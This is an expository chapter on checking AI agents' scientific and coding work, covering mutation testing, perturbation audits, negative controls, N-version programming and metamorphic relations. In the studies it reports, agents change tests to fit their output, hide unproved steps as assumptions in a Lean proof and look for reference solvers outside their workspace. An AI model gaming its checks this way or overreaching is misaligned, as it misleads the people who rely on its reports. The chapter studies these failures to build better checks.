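The two most common weaknesses occurred together in 137 cases. In one, the model GLM-5.2 wrote a solver for three-dimensional vibrations. It confirmed that the solver's stiffness matrix, the table of numbers relating forces to displacements, was symmetric, and that the solver responded properly when the whole body moved without changing shape. Both checks would still pass if every number in the matrix were double its correct value. The solver failed on a distorted shape.

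Loose comparisons are the easiest weakness to spot when reading a test, but they occurred in only 11 of the 249 cases. Most of the other tests either made reasonable comparisons on too few cases or compared the wrong things, so a reviewer who looked only at the margins would have missed the problem in nearly all the others.

Shared errors are harder to find because the test can look thorough. Stronger models made them too. Claude Opus 5 had the fewest wrong submissions of the six models, 19, and seven of those involved a shared error, compared with 11 of 68 for GPT-5.6 Luna. These numbers are too small for a firm comparison, but there is no sign in them that a better model's remaining mistakes are easier for its own tests to catch.

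Changing the test to fit the output varied more between models. The judges found it in 10 of Kimi K3's 37 wrong submissions and in none of GPT-5.6 Sol's 26. Submitting an untested revision depended largely on the set-up. Of the 15 cases, 14 occurred under a rule that required the latest run to have finished without an error but did not require the submitted code to be the code in that run.

The percentages describe only wrong submissions. Hamdi and colleagues did not label the tests behind the 677 correct solvers, and the agents that wrote those solvers may have tested just as few cases, so the study cannot show how much poor coverage raises the risk of a wrong answer. The judges also saw the correct solver and the evaluation results, and it is easy to call tests inadequate after seeing the error they missed.

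A separate part of the study measured test writing directly. A test succeeded if it accepted a correct solver and rejected faulty ones that the researchers had prepared, a method related to mutation testing. The models wrote these tests without running any code. The results suggest that skill at solving a problem is a poor guide to skill at checking the solution. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote the best solvers, with 87.1% correct on the first attempt, but only 49.9% of its tests succeeded. GPT-6 Astra wrote the best tests, with 82.6% succeeding. On one plate-bending task, Fable wrote a correct solver in all five attempts but no successful tests.

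Hamdi and colleagues then divided the work between two agents. A coder wrote the solver, while a tester worked from the task description and could run the solver but not read its source code. Only the tester could approve a submission. In one run, the coder's first solver matched an exact solution to within about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹. The tester tried other loads and meshes, and seven of its 15 tests failed. After one correction, four still failed. The tester then moved the object's entire boundary by the same amount, which should have moved the interior equally, but an interior point ended up in the wrong place. The coder traced this to an incorrect derivative, and the next version passed all 27 of the tester's checks and the independent evaluation.

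With GPT-6 Astra as coder and Fable as tester, 79 of 85 submissions were correct, and 75 were correct with the roles reversed. Both results are much better than those of the six single agents, but those agents were different models. Hamdi and colleagues did not test Astra or Fable as single agents that could run and revise their own code, so some of the improvement may come from that ability rather than from the separate tester.

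### Tests that lock in a fault

A test that copies its expected value from faulty code can also do harm later, because it fails when somebody corrects the code. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) measured how often AI-written tests do this in three widely used Python projects: SciPy for scientific computing, Qiskit for quantum computing and pandas for data analysis.

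They started from 145 real changes that developers had made to these projects and injected small faults into the new code. They kept only faults that the project's own tests had missed but at least one AI-written test could detect, which showed that a better test was possible. For each fault, they gave the model Claude Haiku 4.5 the code before the change, the faulty code after it and the difference between the two, but not the correct version. The model had up to six turns to produce a test that ran the changed lines and passed on the faulty code. The researchers then ran each test on both the faulty and the correct code.

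| Result on faulty code | Result on correct code | Effect of the test | SciPy (3,483 tests) | Qiskit (3,355 tests) | pandas (9,578 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | Pass | Reveals the fault | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Pass | Fail | Enforces the fault | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Pass | Pass | Cannot tell the versions apart | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fail | Fail | Invalid | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

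In every project, several times as many tests required the faulty behaviour as detected it. In SciPy, one injected fault reversed the check for a missing optimiser, so an ordinary call to the function raised an error. The model wrote a test that passes only if the call raises an error.

This result follows partly from the rule that tools of this kind keep a test only if it passes on the current code. A test that reveals a fault in that code fails, and the tool rewrites or discards it. Charoosaei and colleagues could count revealing tests only because they kept the ones that still failed when the model ran out of turns. Across the three projects, 11,027 tests passed on the faulty code, so none of them could reveal the fault, and 2,482 of them would fail once somebody fixed it.

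The researchers then followed the fault-enforcing tests through as many as 49 later changes to the projects. Between 83% and 91% were still enforcing their fault at the end. Nearly all the others dropped out because developers had rewritten the code that contained the fault. At some point during those changes, the developers' own tests caught 36% of these faults in SciPy, but only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas. A developer who corrects one of the remaining faults will see a test fail and have to work out whether the correction or the test is wrong.

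The injected faults were simple and artificial, so the percentages may not carry over to real mistakes. Claude Haiku 4.5 is also a small model, and a stronger one might detect suspicious code more often. But that would help little if the tool still discarded every failing test.

### Who may edit the check

Even a well-designed check loses its value if the agent that has to pass it can change it. Lu and colleagues had to guard against this in their Lean project, where AI agents wrote all 126,367 lines of the proof in 63 days under human supervision. The theorem is a central part of the proof of MIP\*=RE, a result about what a referee can verify by questioning two parties who share quantum entanglement.

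One of the project's safeguards checked a proof's axioms (its unproved starting assumptions) against an approved list and failed if the proof used any others. An agent free to edit that list could turn a failure into a pass by adding an entry. The proof would still depend on the same axioms, so the pass would be worthless as evidence.

An agent can also make a check uninformative by changing what it is applied to. Lean lets users mark an unfinished proof with `sorry`, but the number of these markers can understate how much work remains. On 29 April 2026 only one was left in the project, in the main theorem, while 114 of the 283 definitions and theorems that corresponded to the paper were still incomplete. In some places, agents had added a step they could not prove as an assumption, so the file compiled without a proof of that step. An early draft of the main theorem had assumed its own conclusion.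 When reviewers had the agents restore the intended statements, the number of `sorry` markers rose to ten before falling to zero on 23 May.

Lu and colleagues responded by adding automatic checks for such assumptions and restricting agents' control over the review rules. Agents could propose changes to the reviewers' instructions, but reviewers judged each proposal under the existing instructions, so an agent could not relax a rule and benefit from it in the same submission.

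A check can also pass because the agent had access to the answers. In Hamdi and colleagues' preliminary runs, some agents tried to find the correct solvers outside their own workspace, and the researchers then isolated the agents from those files. An agent that copied a correct solver would have passed the evaluation without showing that it could write one.

*VeriLoop* applies the same idea to the wording of claims. Its ledger records what each claim says, which measure it concerns and which data it covers, and it blocks any rewording after the latest evidence has come in. This is meant to stop an agent from changing its hypothesis to match a weak result. However, an agent can bypass a failed check by entering a name and a written reason, neither of which the tool verifies. The tool also cannot prove that the ledger is unaltered unless an external version-control system keeps a copy.

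## Introducing errors on purpose to test the check

Mutation testing measures how well a check detects errors that a tester introduces on purpose. The tester makes copies of a program, each with one small change, and counts how many of these copies, called mutants, the check rejects. *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) is an influential early account of the method. It also works on scientific claims, where the tester can change the claim or the data as well as the code.

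### Mutants, survivors and the score

The tester begins with a program that passes the check. A tool then makes altered copies of the program, called mutants. It changes a plus sign to a minus sign in one copy, changes "less than" to "less than or equal to" in another, and deletes a block of statements in a third. The tester runs the check on each mutant. A mutant is rejected if it fails and survives if it passes.

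The survivors are often more useful than the count, because each one is an error that the check would have missed. Sometimes no test case reaches the changed line. Sometimes one does, but the margin is too wide to tell the two answers apart. The tester adds a case that rejects the survivor and repeats the process. The result is usually given as a score:

mutation score = rejected mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

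An equivalent mutant looks different from the original but behaves identically, so no check could reject it. *Lecture 2*, a set of course notes, gives the example of a function that finds the smaller of two numbers by returning *a* if *a* < *b* and *b* otherwise. Changing < to ≤ makes the function return *a* instead of *b* when the two are equal, so the result is the same.

No program can identify every equivalent mutant. Suppose a program runs a long calculation and then prints a result, and the mutant changes only the printing line. The mutant is equivalent if and only if the calculation never ends, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this for every calculation. Testers therefore have to estimate the number of equivalent mutants or inspect the survivors by hand. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, treat the number as negligible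 and leave these mutants in the total. Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, cite estimates of 5% to 20%, which is enough to change a check's score noticeably. If 10 of 100 mutants are equivalent and a check rejects 81, its score is 81 of 90, or 90%, but a tester who left the equivalent ones in the total would report 81%.

A program can be wrong in endless ways, but mutation testing tries only small changes. Two assumptions justify this restriction. The competent-programmer hypothesis is that a program is either correct or close to a correct one. The coupling effect is that tests which detect simple errors also tend to detect complex ones. DeMillo and colleagues claimed the coupling effect only for "many cases".

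AI agents can break the first assumption. No single small change would have turned the evaluation script that added random noise to a fixed success rate of 0.85 into one that counts successes.

Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, tested the method on 11 programs with 25 known errors. They made the test deliberately hard by having an expert who knew the errors look for test inputs on which the faulty program gave right answers while all its non-equivalent mutants failed. The expert could not find such inputs for 20 of the errors, so any set of inputs that rejected the mutants would have exposed those errors too. Merely running every branch of the programs would have exposed only eight.

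Three of the five errors that escaped were omissions, such as a special case the programmer had forgotten. Omissions are an inherent weakness of the method because the tool can only alter code that exists.

### The sum of the first *n* cubes

A simple check of the claim that 1³ + 2³ + ... + *n*³ = (*n*(*n*+1)/2)² adds up the cubes one by one and compares the total with the formula. A tester can find out which values of *n* make this a good check by replacing the formula with wrong ones. The true totals are 1 for *n* = 1 and 9 for *n* = 2.

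| Formula | Difference from the claim | *n* = 1 | *n* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (*n*(*n*+1)/2)² | None | 1 | 9 |
| *n*(*n*+1)/2 | The square is missing | 1 | 3 |
| *n*³ | Only the last cube is counted | 1 | 8 |
| *n*(*n*+1)(2*n*+1)/6 | This is the sum of the squares | 1 | 5 |
| (*n*(*n*−1)/2)² | A plus has become a minus | 0 | 1 |
| (−*n*(*n*+1)/2)² | An extra minus sign | 1 | 9 |

The last formula is an equivalent mutant, since squaring removes the minus sign. The other four are wrong. A check at *n* = 1 rejects only one of them, a score of 25%. A check at *n* = 2 rejects all four.

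A score of 100% still doesn't prove the claim. The formula 8*n* − 7 also gives 1 and 9, and it first goes wrong at *n* = 3, where it gives 17 instead of 36. The tester left this formula out of the list, and no list could contain every wrong formula.

Agreement at five values of *n* is enough to prove the claim for every *n*. Each total exceeds the one before it by *n*³, and a sequence that grows by a polynomial of degree 3 is itself a polynomial of degree 4. The claimed formula is also a polynomial of degree 4. If the two were different, their difference would be a nonzero polynomial of degree at most 4, which can be zero at no more than four points. The sum and the formula agree at five points, *n* = 1 to 5, where both give 1, 9, 36, 100 and 225, so they are the same polynomial.

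Four points would have been too few, because adding (*n*−1)(*n*−2)(*n*−3)(*n*−4) to the correct formula changes nothing for *n* = 1 to 4 but gives 249 instead of 225 for *n* = 5. Without the limit on the degree, five would be too few as well. Multiplying the added term by (*n*−5) gives a formula that is right up to *n* = 5 and wrong at *n* = 6. Checking the five sums proves the formula only because the degree argument has already ruled out every alternative of this kind. An agent that confirms the first seven Borwein integrals has checked more cases, but it has no argument that limits the alternatives.

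Budd and colleagues proved similar results for some restricted kinds of program. One result covers LISP programs that can only take a nested list apart and put pieces of it together again, without loops or conditions. If two such programs do no unnecessary work and give the same output on one input whose elements are all different, they give the same output on every input. Because the elements differ, each piece of the output can be traced to its place in the input. With the input (*a*, *a*), a program that swaps the elements gives the same output as one that leaves them alone.

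A decision table lists the actions to take under each combination of yes-or-no conditions. Under certain assumptions, test inputs that reject every mutant that changes a single entry of a table also reject every other wrong table with the same conditions and actions. One assumption is that no two rules lead to the same actions. Budd and colleagues give an example without this assumption, in which two tables agree on eight inputs that reject all the mutants of the first table but disagree on a ninth input.

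### From a score to a likelihood ratio

For most scientific software, nobody can limit the alternatives this way, so the mutation score is only an estimate of how often the check catches false claims. If true claims nearly always pass and false claims pass as often as mutants do, a check with mutation score *d* has a likelihood ratio of about 1/(1 − *d*). A score of 80% gives a ratio of 5, and 95% gives 20.

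The condition that false claims pass as often as mutants do is hard to meet. Suppose a check rejects 95% of mutants, but only half of the agent's real errors are slips like the mutants. The other half are misreadings of the task, and the check rejects only 10% of those. Then 47.5% of false claims pass, and the ratio is about 2 rather than 20.

A perfect score also needs careful interpretation, because the formula would make the ratio infinite. If a check rejects all of 60 randomly chosen mutants, the rule of three puts the pass rate of mutants below about 5%, so the ratio could be as low as 20. This assumes that the 60 trials are independent. In a study at Google, *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021) found that most mutants of the same line get the same result, so 60 mutants spread over ten lines may provide little more evidence than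 ten independent mutants.

A study by Sion and April shows how far a mutation score can differ from the detection rate for other errors. An AI agent built three small web-style services and wrote tests for them. The tests had a median mutation score of 95.2%, which would give a likelihood ratio of about 21. But they detected only 85.1% of 46 faults that people or other models had designed and planted, which would give a ratio of 6.7. One planted fault affected the keys that stop a retried payment from going through twice, tying them to a login session instead of a user. The agent had written this part correctly but had never tested it.

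We can't treat either ratio as the true one. Sion and April kept only faults that passed a basic set of tests, so those faults were harder to detect than average. The agent's own final programs were all correct, which left no real errors for comparison. Hand-planted faults may also be too hard to detect in general. Andrews (2005) found that they seemed harder to detect than real faults, while automatically generated mutants were similar to real faults.

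The planted faults were still useful for comparing testers. A second agent, using the same model but starting without the first one's conversation, detected 95.4% of them. An agent using another company's model detected 85.1%, no more than the builder's own tests. Since the study compared only one pair of models, the other company's model may have been weaker at testing.

### Whether mutants resemble real errors

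The best-known evidence comes from a 2014 experiment on 357 real faults in five open-source programs. Its lead author revisited the experiment in a keynote talk, *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* (Just, 2024). Sets of tests that rejected more mutants also tended to detect more of the real faults, even after the researchers allowed for coverage, the share of the code that the tests run.

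Even when there is such a correlation, some faults may have no mutant like them. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (2023) compared 32,002 mutants with 144 real faults and found a strongly matching mutant for only about half of the faults.

The largest industrial study is Google's. When a programmer there submits a code change, a tool mutates the changed lines and shows the programmer and reviewers a few of the mutants that survive the tests. It makes at most one mutant per line and shows at most seven per file. Google does not calculate a mutation score because this would take too much computing at its scale and programmers would find the score hard to act on.

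Petrović and colleagues analysed nearly 15 million of these mutants, generated over six years. The more often programmers had seen mutants in a file, the more tests they wrote for it and the fewer later mutants their tests missed. The study wasn't fully randomised, but the researchers ruled out some other explanations, such as larger code changes.

They also examined 1,502 high-priority bugs that programmers had already fixed. For each one, they made mutants of the affected lines and looked for a mutant that survived the old tests but failed the tests that came with the fix. Such a mutant would have pointed to the missing test before the bug caused trouble. They found one for 1,043 of the bugs, or 70%. The tool would therefore have had a relevant mutant to report for those bugs, but we don't know whether the programmer would have acted on it.

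The researchers inspected 50 of the other bugs to find out why they had no such mutant. For 27 of them, a better or additional kind of mutation might have worked, such as replacing one variable with another. For the remaining 23, no obvious mutation existed. Some of these bugs were in configurations, and others were in the specification the code was meant to follow. Petrović and colleagues conclude that mutation testing helps to assess whether programmers have implemented an algorithm correctly, but not whether they have chosen the correct algorithm. This is a serious limit for scientific claims, because a program can calculate a mean correctly when it should calculate a median, and mutants of the code for the mean won't reveal the problem.

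Facebook, now Meta, tried to make the mutants more relevant. *What It Would Take to Use Mutation Testing in Industry* (2020) estimates that around 90% of Google's mutants may be wasted effort. Facebook's researchers used a partly automatic method to learn which changes were worth making and in what surrounding code. Sion and April describe a later Meta system, ACH, which makes mutants that represent particular classes of fault and then writes tests that reject those mutants.

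Language models can also produce more realistic mutants. Wang and colleagues built a system that looks up real bugs in similar code and gives them to the model as examples. They evaluated it on 1,991 real Java bugs, using the tests known to expose each one. Those tests also detected the system's mutants for 92.6% of the bugs, compared with 57.9% for an earlier method based on language models. But the mutants still resembled the real bugs only loosely, with an average score of 0.38 on a scale where 1 means that exactly the same tests fail on both.

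Kiele and colleagues instead aimed to find gaps in a set of tests. They gave language models a correct program and its tests, and asked for a version with a subtle bug that would still pass. They then used a much larger set of hidden tests to check whether the bug was real.

| Source of the mutants | Real bugs that passed the original tests: HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that saw the tests | 87.7% | 79.1% |
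| Language model that did not see the tests | 12.2% | 23.0% |
| Rule-based tool | 4.4% | 5.7% |

HumanEval and MBPP are collections of short Python problems. HumanEval has an average of about eight original tests per problem, and MBPP has about three. The same tests look strong or very weak depending on where the mutants come from. Mutants aimed at gaps in a check are good for improving it, but a score based on them would understate how well the check detects ordinary mistakes. For an estimate of the likelihood ratio, the mutants should be as similar as possible to the errors the agent makes.

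### When the program is already wrong

Mutation testing measures whether a check reacts to changes, not whether the expected answer is right. The faulty beam solver from the previous section, which returns 3.7 mm instead of 5.0 mm, shows the difference.

Mutants would expose most of the empty checks written for that solver. Changes to the stiffness formula survive both the test on unloaded beams and the test that takes its expected value from `bending_stiffness`, and a check that ignores its own failures rejects no mutants. But the check whose expected value of 3.7 was copied from the solver's output would reject every mutant that changes the answer for that beam, so it could score close to 100% even though 3.7 is wrong.

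An AI model that writes tests from buggy code can write a test that requires the wrong answer. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, collected 101,123 tests written by 11 language models for Java code with known bugs. Each model wrote tests from the correct version of the code and, separately, from the buggy version. One function was meant to report that two pieces of text were equal if they contained the same characters, but the buggy version returned "false" when the texts were stored in two different formats. The same model wrote a test that required "true" when given the correct code and a test that required "false" when given the buggy code.

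When tests were written from correct code, models with higher mutation scores, meaning their tests rejected a larger share of mutants, also detected more of the real bugs. The correlation was 0.86, but it was based on only 13 data points, including two each from two models that ran in two modes. It fell to between 0.70 and 0.83 when Zhao and colleagues compared sets with equal numbers of tests. Within any one model, groups of test sets with higher scores were only slightly better at finding bugs. A high average score is therefore a reason to choose one model over another as a test writer, but weak evidence that a particular set of its tests would catch a particular bug.

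When Zhao and colleagues calculated the score using only mutants in code that the tests had run, the correlation across models fell to 0.49 and was no longer statistically significant. A set of tests can do well on this version of the score by thoroughly checking only a small part of the code.

Zhao and colleagues did not calculate a mutation score for tests written from buggy code. Mutation scoring requires tests that pass on the original program, so it would exclude the tests that expose the bug.

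On buggy code, tests that covered more of the program were hardly more likely to expose the bug. A mutation score can therefore support a check only when there is another reason to trust the expected answers.

### Changing the claim or the data

A scientific check can be tested in the same way without touching the analysis code. In *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) propose a "fidelity audit" to determine whether a check addressed the claim its author made. In one step, the perturbation test, the auditor changes one hypothesis, constant or data item and runs the check again. If the item matters to the claim but the check still passes, the check was not using that item.

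Suppose the 40 scores in the raw file average exactly 12.4. The two scripts for the claim "the treated group's mean is 12.4" behave very differently when we introduce errors on purpose.

| Change | Recount script | Read-back script |
|---|---|---|
| The claimed mean becomes 12.9 throughout | Fails | Passes |
| One treated patient's row is missing | Fails | Passes |
| One treated patient's score rises by 10 | Fails | Passes |
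| One treated patient's score rises by 1 | Passes | Passes |
| One untreated patient's score rises by 10 | Passes | Passes |

The read-back script passes every time, as any empty check would. The recount script passes twice, for different reasons. It passes when one treated score is raised by 1 because this moves the mean by only 0.025, which is within the margin of 0.05. That result shows a limit on how small an error the script can detect. The script also passes when an untreated patient's score is changed. That score has no bearing on the claim, so a failure there would have meant the script was faulty.

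Perturbation tests have a version of equivalent mutants, because some changes to a claim leave it true. One example claim from Eigner and colleagues is that the largest value of *x*e^(−*x*), for *x* of zero or more, is 0.37. The exact maximum is 1/e, about 0.368, at *x* = 1. If the auditor changes the condition to "*x* of 2 or more", the maximum falls to about 0.27 and a good check should fail. A check that merely compared a stored value of 1/e with 0.37 would still pass. But if the auditor removes the condition and allows every real number, the maximum stays the same, because the function is negative when *x* is negative. Somebody has to know the mathematics to recognise that a pass is then correct. Similarly, when a condition is removed from a theorem in a proof assistant, somebody has to work out whether the theorem is still true without it.

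Eigner and colleagues did not run the audit on their example. They ran only the earlier stage, in which three mathematical tools checked the claims. The idea behind the perturbation test is well founded because it applies mutation testing to a claim, but nobody yet knows how many unfaithful checks the full audit would find.

The evidence behind a claim can also contain planted defects. Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026), in *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, studied AI agents that configure computer networks. After a change, their system collects readings from the routers in a file, and an AI verifier decides whether the file shows that the change worked. The researchers took six sound files and made four altered versions of each. Every altered file had one defect:

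- a reading that was out of date
- output from a command that was not on the approved list
- a reading that a later one contradicted
- a summary presented as raw output from a router

All 24 altered files were correctly formatted and passed the system's existing automatic rules. Two AI verifiers, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, then judged each file three times, without labels and in random order. Both accepted all six sound files and all 24 altered ones. For these defects, the verifiers' approval had a likelihood ratio of 1, so it was no evidence that a file was sound. Each verifier gave each file the same verdict all three times, so asking again or taking a majority vote would not have helped.

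A simple program with fixed rules accepted the six valid files and rejected all 24 altered ones. Accepting the valid files matters because a program that rejected everything would also have caught the 24 defects. But Zhang and colleagues had written the rules for the four kinds of defect they planted, so the perfect result shows that the rules worked as intended, not that they would catch other kinds. The failure of the AI verifiers is more informative, though both models were small and a stronger one might have done better.

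An earlier experiment in the same study planted problems that even a skilled interpreter could not have found from the readings alone, because the defect was in where or when the readings were taken. In 27 files, the readings looked satisfactory but came from the wrong router, had been swapped for others or dated from before a fault. A method that judged only the content accepted all 27 files, while rules that checked the source and age of each reading rejected them all.

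### Negative controls and blind injections

Experimental scientists tested their methods on cases with known answers long before AI agents existed. One such case is a negative control, in which the effect under study cannot be present. If the method reports an effect anyway, something else is producing it. For example, studies of flu vaccination in older people found that vaccinated people died less often even before the flu season began, when the vaccine could not yet have been protecting them from flu. They must have been healthier to begin with, so the vaccine could not account for all of the difference in deaths during the season.

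An agent's data analysis can have a negative control too. Randomly shuffling the labels "treated" and "untreated" removes any real connection between the treatment and the symptom scores. If the analysis still reports a benefit in most shuffled datasets, it would report one whether or not the treatment worked. Shuffling estimates how often the analysis reports a benefit that doesn't exist, but it can't show whether the analysis would find a real effect, since a program that always reported "no effect" would also pass.

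Physicists at LIGO, the American observatory that detects gravitational waves, test for both kinds of failure. For the negative control, they shift one detector's recordings in time relative to another's. A real wave reaches both sites within about a hundredth of a second, so any match in the shifted recordings must be a coincidence of noise. To test whether they would recognise a real wave, they add artificial signals to the data and count how many the software finds.

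A few of these artificial signals were blind injections, which almost everyone in the collaboration had to treat as possibly real. In September 2010, a small group secretly moved the mirrors in the detectors to imitate a wave from two merging objects. The other scientists found the signal and calculated that noise would produce one as strong less than once in 7,000 years. They spent about six months on the analysis and wrote a paper announcing the discovery. In March 2011, after writing the paper, they opened a sealed envelope and learned that the signal was artificial.

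Two or three such exercises are too few to measure a detection rate, so LIGO uses large numbers of ordinary artificial signals for that. But a blind injection tests parts of the process that those signals don't, including the scientists' judgement about whether to announce a result. In an earlier blind injection, in 2007, the scientists noticed the artificial signal, which a software test would have counted as found, but they did not consider it strong enough to claim a detection.

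## Where the expected answer comes from

Planted errors are easy to score because the person who planted them knows what the check should find. A new scientific result has no known correct answer to compare it with. If an agent calculates that a new bridge design will vibrate 2.1 times a second, nobody can look up the right number. Software testers call this the oracle problem. The check still has to compare the result with something that could show it is wrong, and each possible comparison catches some errors and misses others.

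### A second program

The expected answer can come from a second program that somebody else writes from the same description. If the two programs disagree, at least one is wrong. Their agreement is stronger evidence when they are less likely to make the same mistake.

Engineers have built safety systems on this idea, which they call N-version programming. Several teams each write a program from the same specification, the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority's output. The Airbus A310 ran two programs for its wing flaps and disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much. Some supporters also proposed testing software by running two versions on huge numbers of inputs and accepting every output on which they agreed. All of this assumed that separately written programs fail independently. If two programs each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent,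 both fail on only one input in a million.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested that assumption by asking 27 students at two American universities to write the same program without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from simulated radar readings whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and it produced 241 yes-or-no results along the way. Each version first had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the outputs with those of a 28th program, which had already gone through several million tests.

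Six versions never failed, and even the worst was right in 99% of cases. But two or more versions failed together in 1,255 cases, almost ten times as many as if they had failed independently. In two of those cases, eight versions failed.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but can change the result after rounding. Others made a mistake when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. The points do if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people into the same mistakes. They did not blame the specification for these faults.

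Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They used 69 combinations of agent system, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 initial cases. In the million further cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

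The most common mistake was in calculating the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. Agents made this mistake in Python, Rust and Pascal, so a rewrite in another language could easily have repeated it.

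Extra versions still reduced failures. When Ron and colleagues took the majority output of every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures per million cases fell from 387 to 131. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested such votes using 12 models and 224 programming problems. With three versions from at least two models, voting achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When one model wrote all the versions, voting achieved 27% with three versions and 24% with five. Asking the model for an unconventional solution made almost no difference.

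These studies count failures on the same input, but comparing the programs' outputs would miss only the failures where the wrong answers match. Wrong yes-or-no answers always do, but two wrong ten-digit stress values will rarely match unless the programs share a mistake.

When one model writes both versions, their agreement is good evidence against slips that vary from one attempt to the next, such as a mistyped index, but poor evidence against a misreading the model makes every time. Tests a model writes for its own code have the same weakness. Hamdi and colleagues found a shared error or unchecked assumption in 28.5% of the wrong solvers they examined.

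Using different models helps less than one might hope, because models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on legal questions. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of those questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%.

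Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the probability that two checkers both accept a false claim:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims that each checker accepts, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. The next table uses two checkers that each accept 5% of false claims and all true ones.

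| Correlation | False claims that both accept | Likelihood ratio if both accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 400 |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 60 |
| 1 | 5% | 20 |

Even a modest correlation removes most of the benefit of the second checker. But the formula also includes the two error rates, and a checker that differs more may be less accurate. For each of 15 models, Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict from the model's internal activity whether a statement was true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly. Someone choosing a second model as a checker should therefore consider its accuracy on similar problems as well as who made it.

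### Relations between answers

A check can catch some errors without a second program or a known answer. Gorbett and colleagues also gave their models pairs of statements such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both has made a mistake, whichever statement is true. This method can't detect the error if a model accepts only the false statement, because its answers are consistent.

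Metamorphic testing, named in *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998), checks whether a program's answers relate to each other as they must. One of the paper's examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a large network. Checking that no shorter route exists is difficult, but if every link runs both ways, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A. A program with a faulty update step may give different distances for the two directions.

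The sine function has many such relations. *Datamorphic Testing* (2019) uses the rule that two angles adding up to π have the same sine, which means that sin(π − *x*) = sin *x*. A tester can compare the program's outputs for 0.7 and π − 0.7 without knowing the sine of either. As *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out, one relation can serve as the oracle for millions of generated inputs. More inputs don't help, however, if the error preserves the relation. *PSALM* (2025) gives two more relations for sine:

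sin(−*x*) = −sin *x*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* sin(π/2 − *y*) + sin *y* sin(π/2 − *x*)

The table shows how five wrong programs for sin *x* would do on all three.

| What the program calculates | sin(π − *x*) = sin *x* | sin(−*x*) = −sin *x* | Rule for sin(*x* + *y*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| cos *x* | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| The sine of *x* degrees instead of *x* radians | Fails | Passes | Fails |
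| 2 sin *x* | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| 0 for every *x* | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| sin 5*x* | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The last two programs pass at every input. A known value can expose them, but not every known value will. The sine of π/2 is 1, which rules out the program that always returns 0. The program that computes sin 5*x* correctly returns 1 at π/2 and 1/2 at π/6, but at π/4 it returns −0.707 instead of 0.707.

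Relations are most useful when somebody has proved that every correct program must satisfy them. Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, derived such relations for optimisation models, which AI systems now write from descriptions in ordinary language. These models look for the best plan under limits such as a budget. A larger budget, for example, can never make the best possible plan worse, so if raising the budget worsens the result, the model is wrong. The tester can find this error without having a correct model to compare against.

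Li and Hai's tests flagged none of the correct models they were tried on. A rival method flagged 54.9% of the same models because it required every important change to move the result by at least 5%. Li and Hai's tests detected 56.1% of the main kinds of planted error, so a pass is much weaker evidence than a failure.

Li and Hai also proved which errors their tests cannot detect. The tests miss an omitted limit if it would not have restricted the plan at any tested value. Tests that change one number at a time also miss a single coefficient that is wrong by a constant factor, such as a cost in the wrong units. Swapping all the numbers between two interchangeable products can expose that error, because the best total should stay the same.

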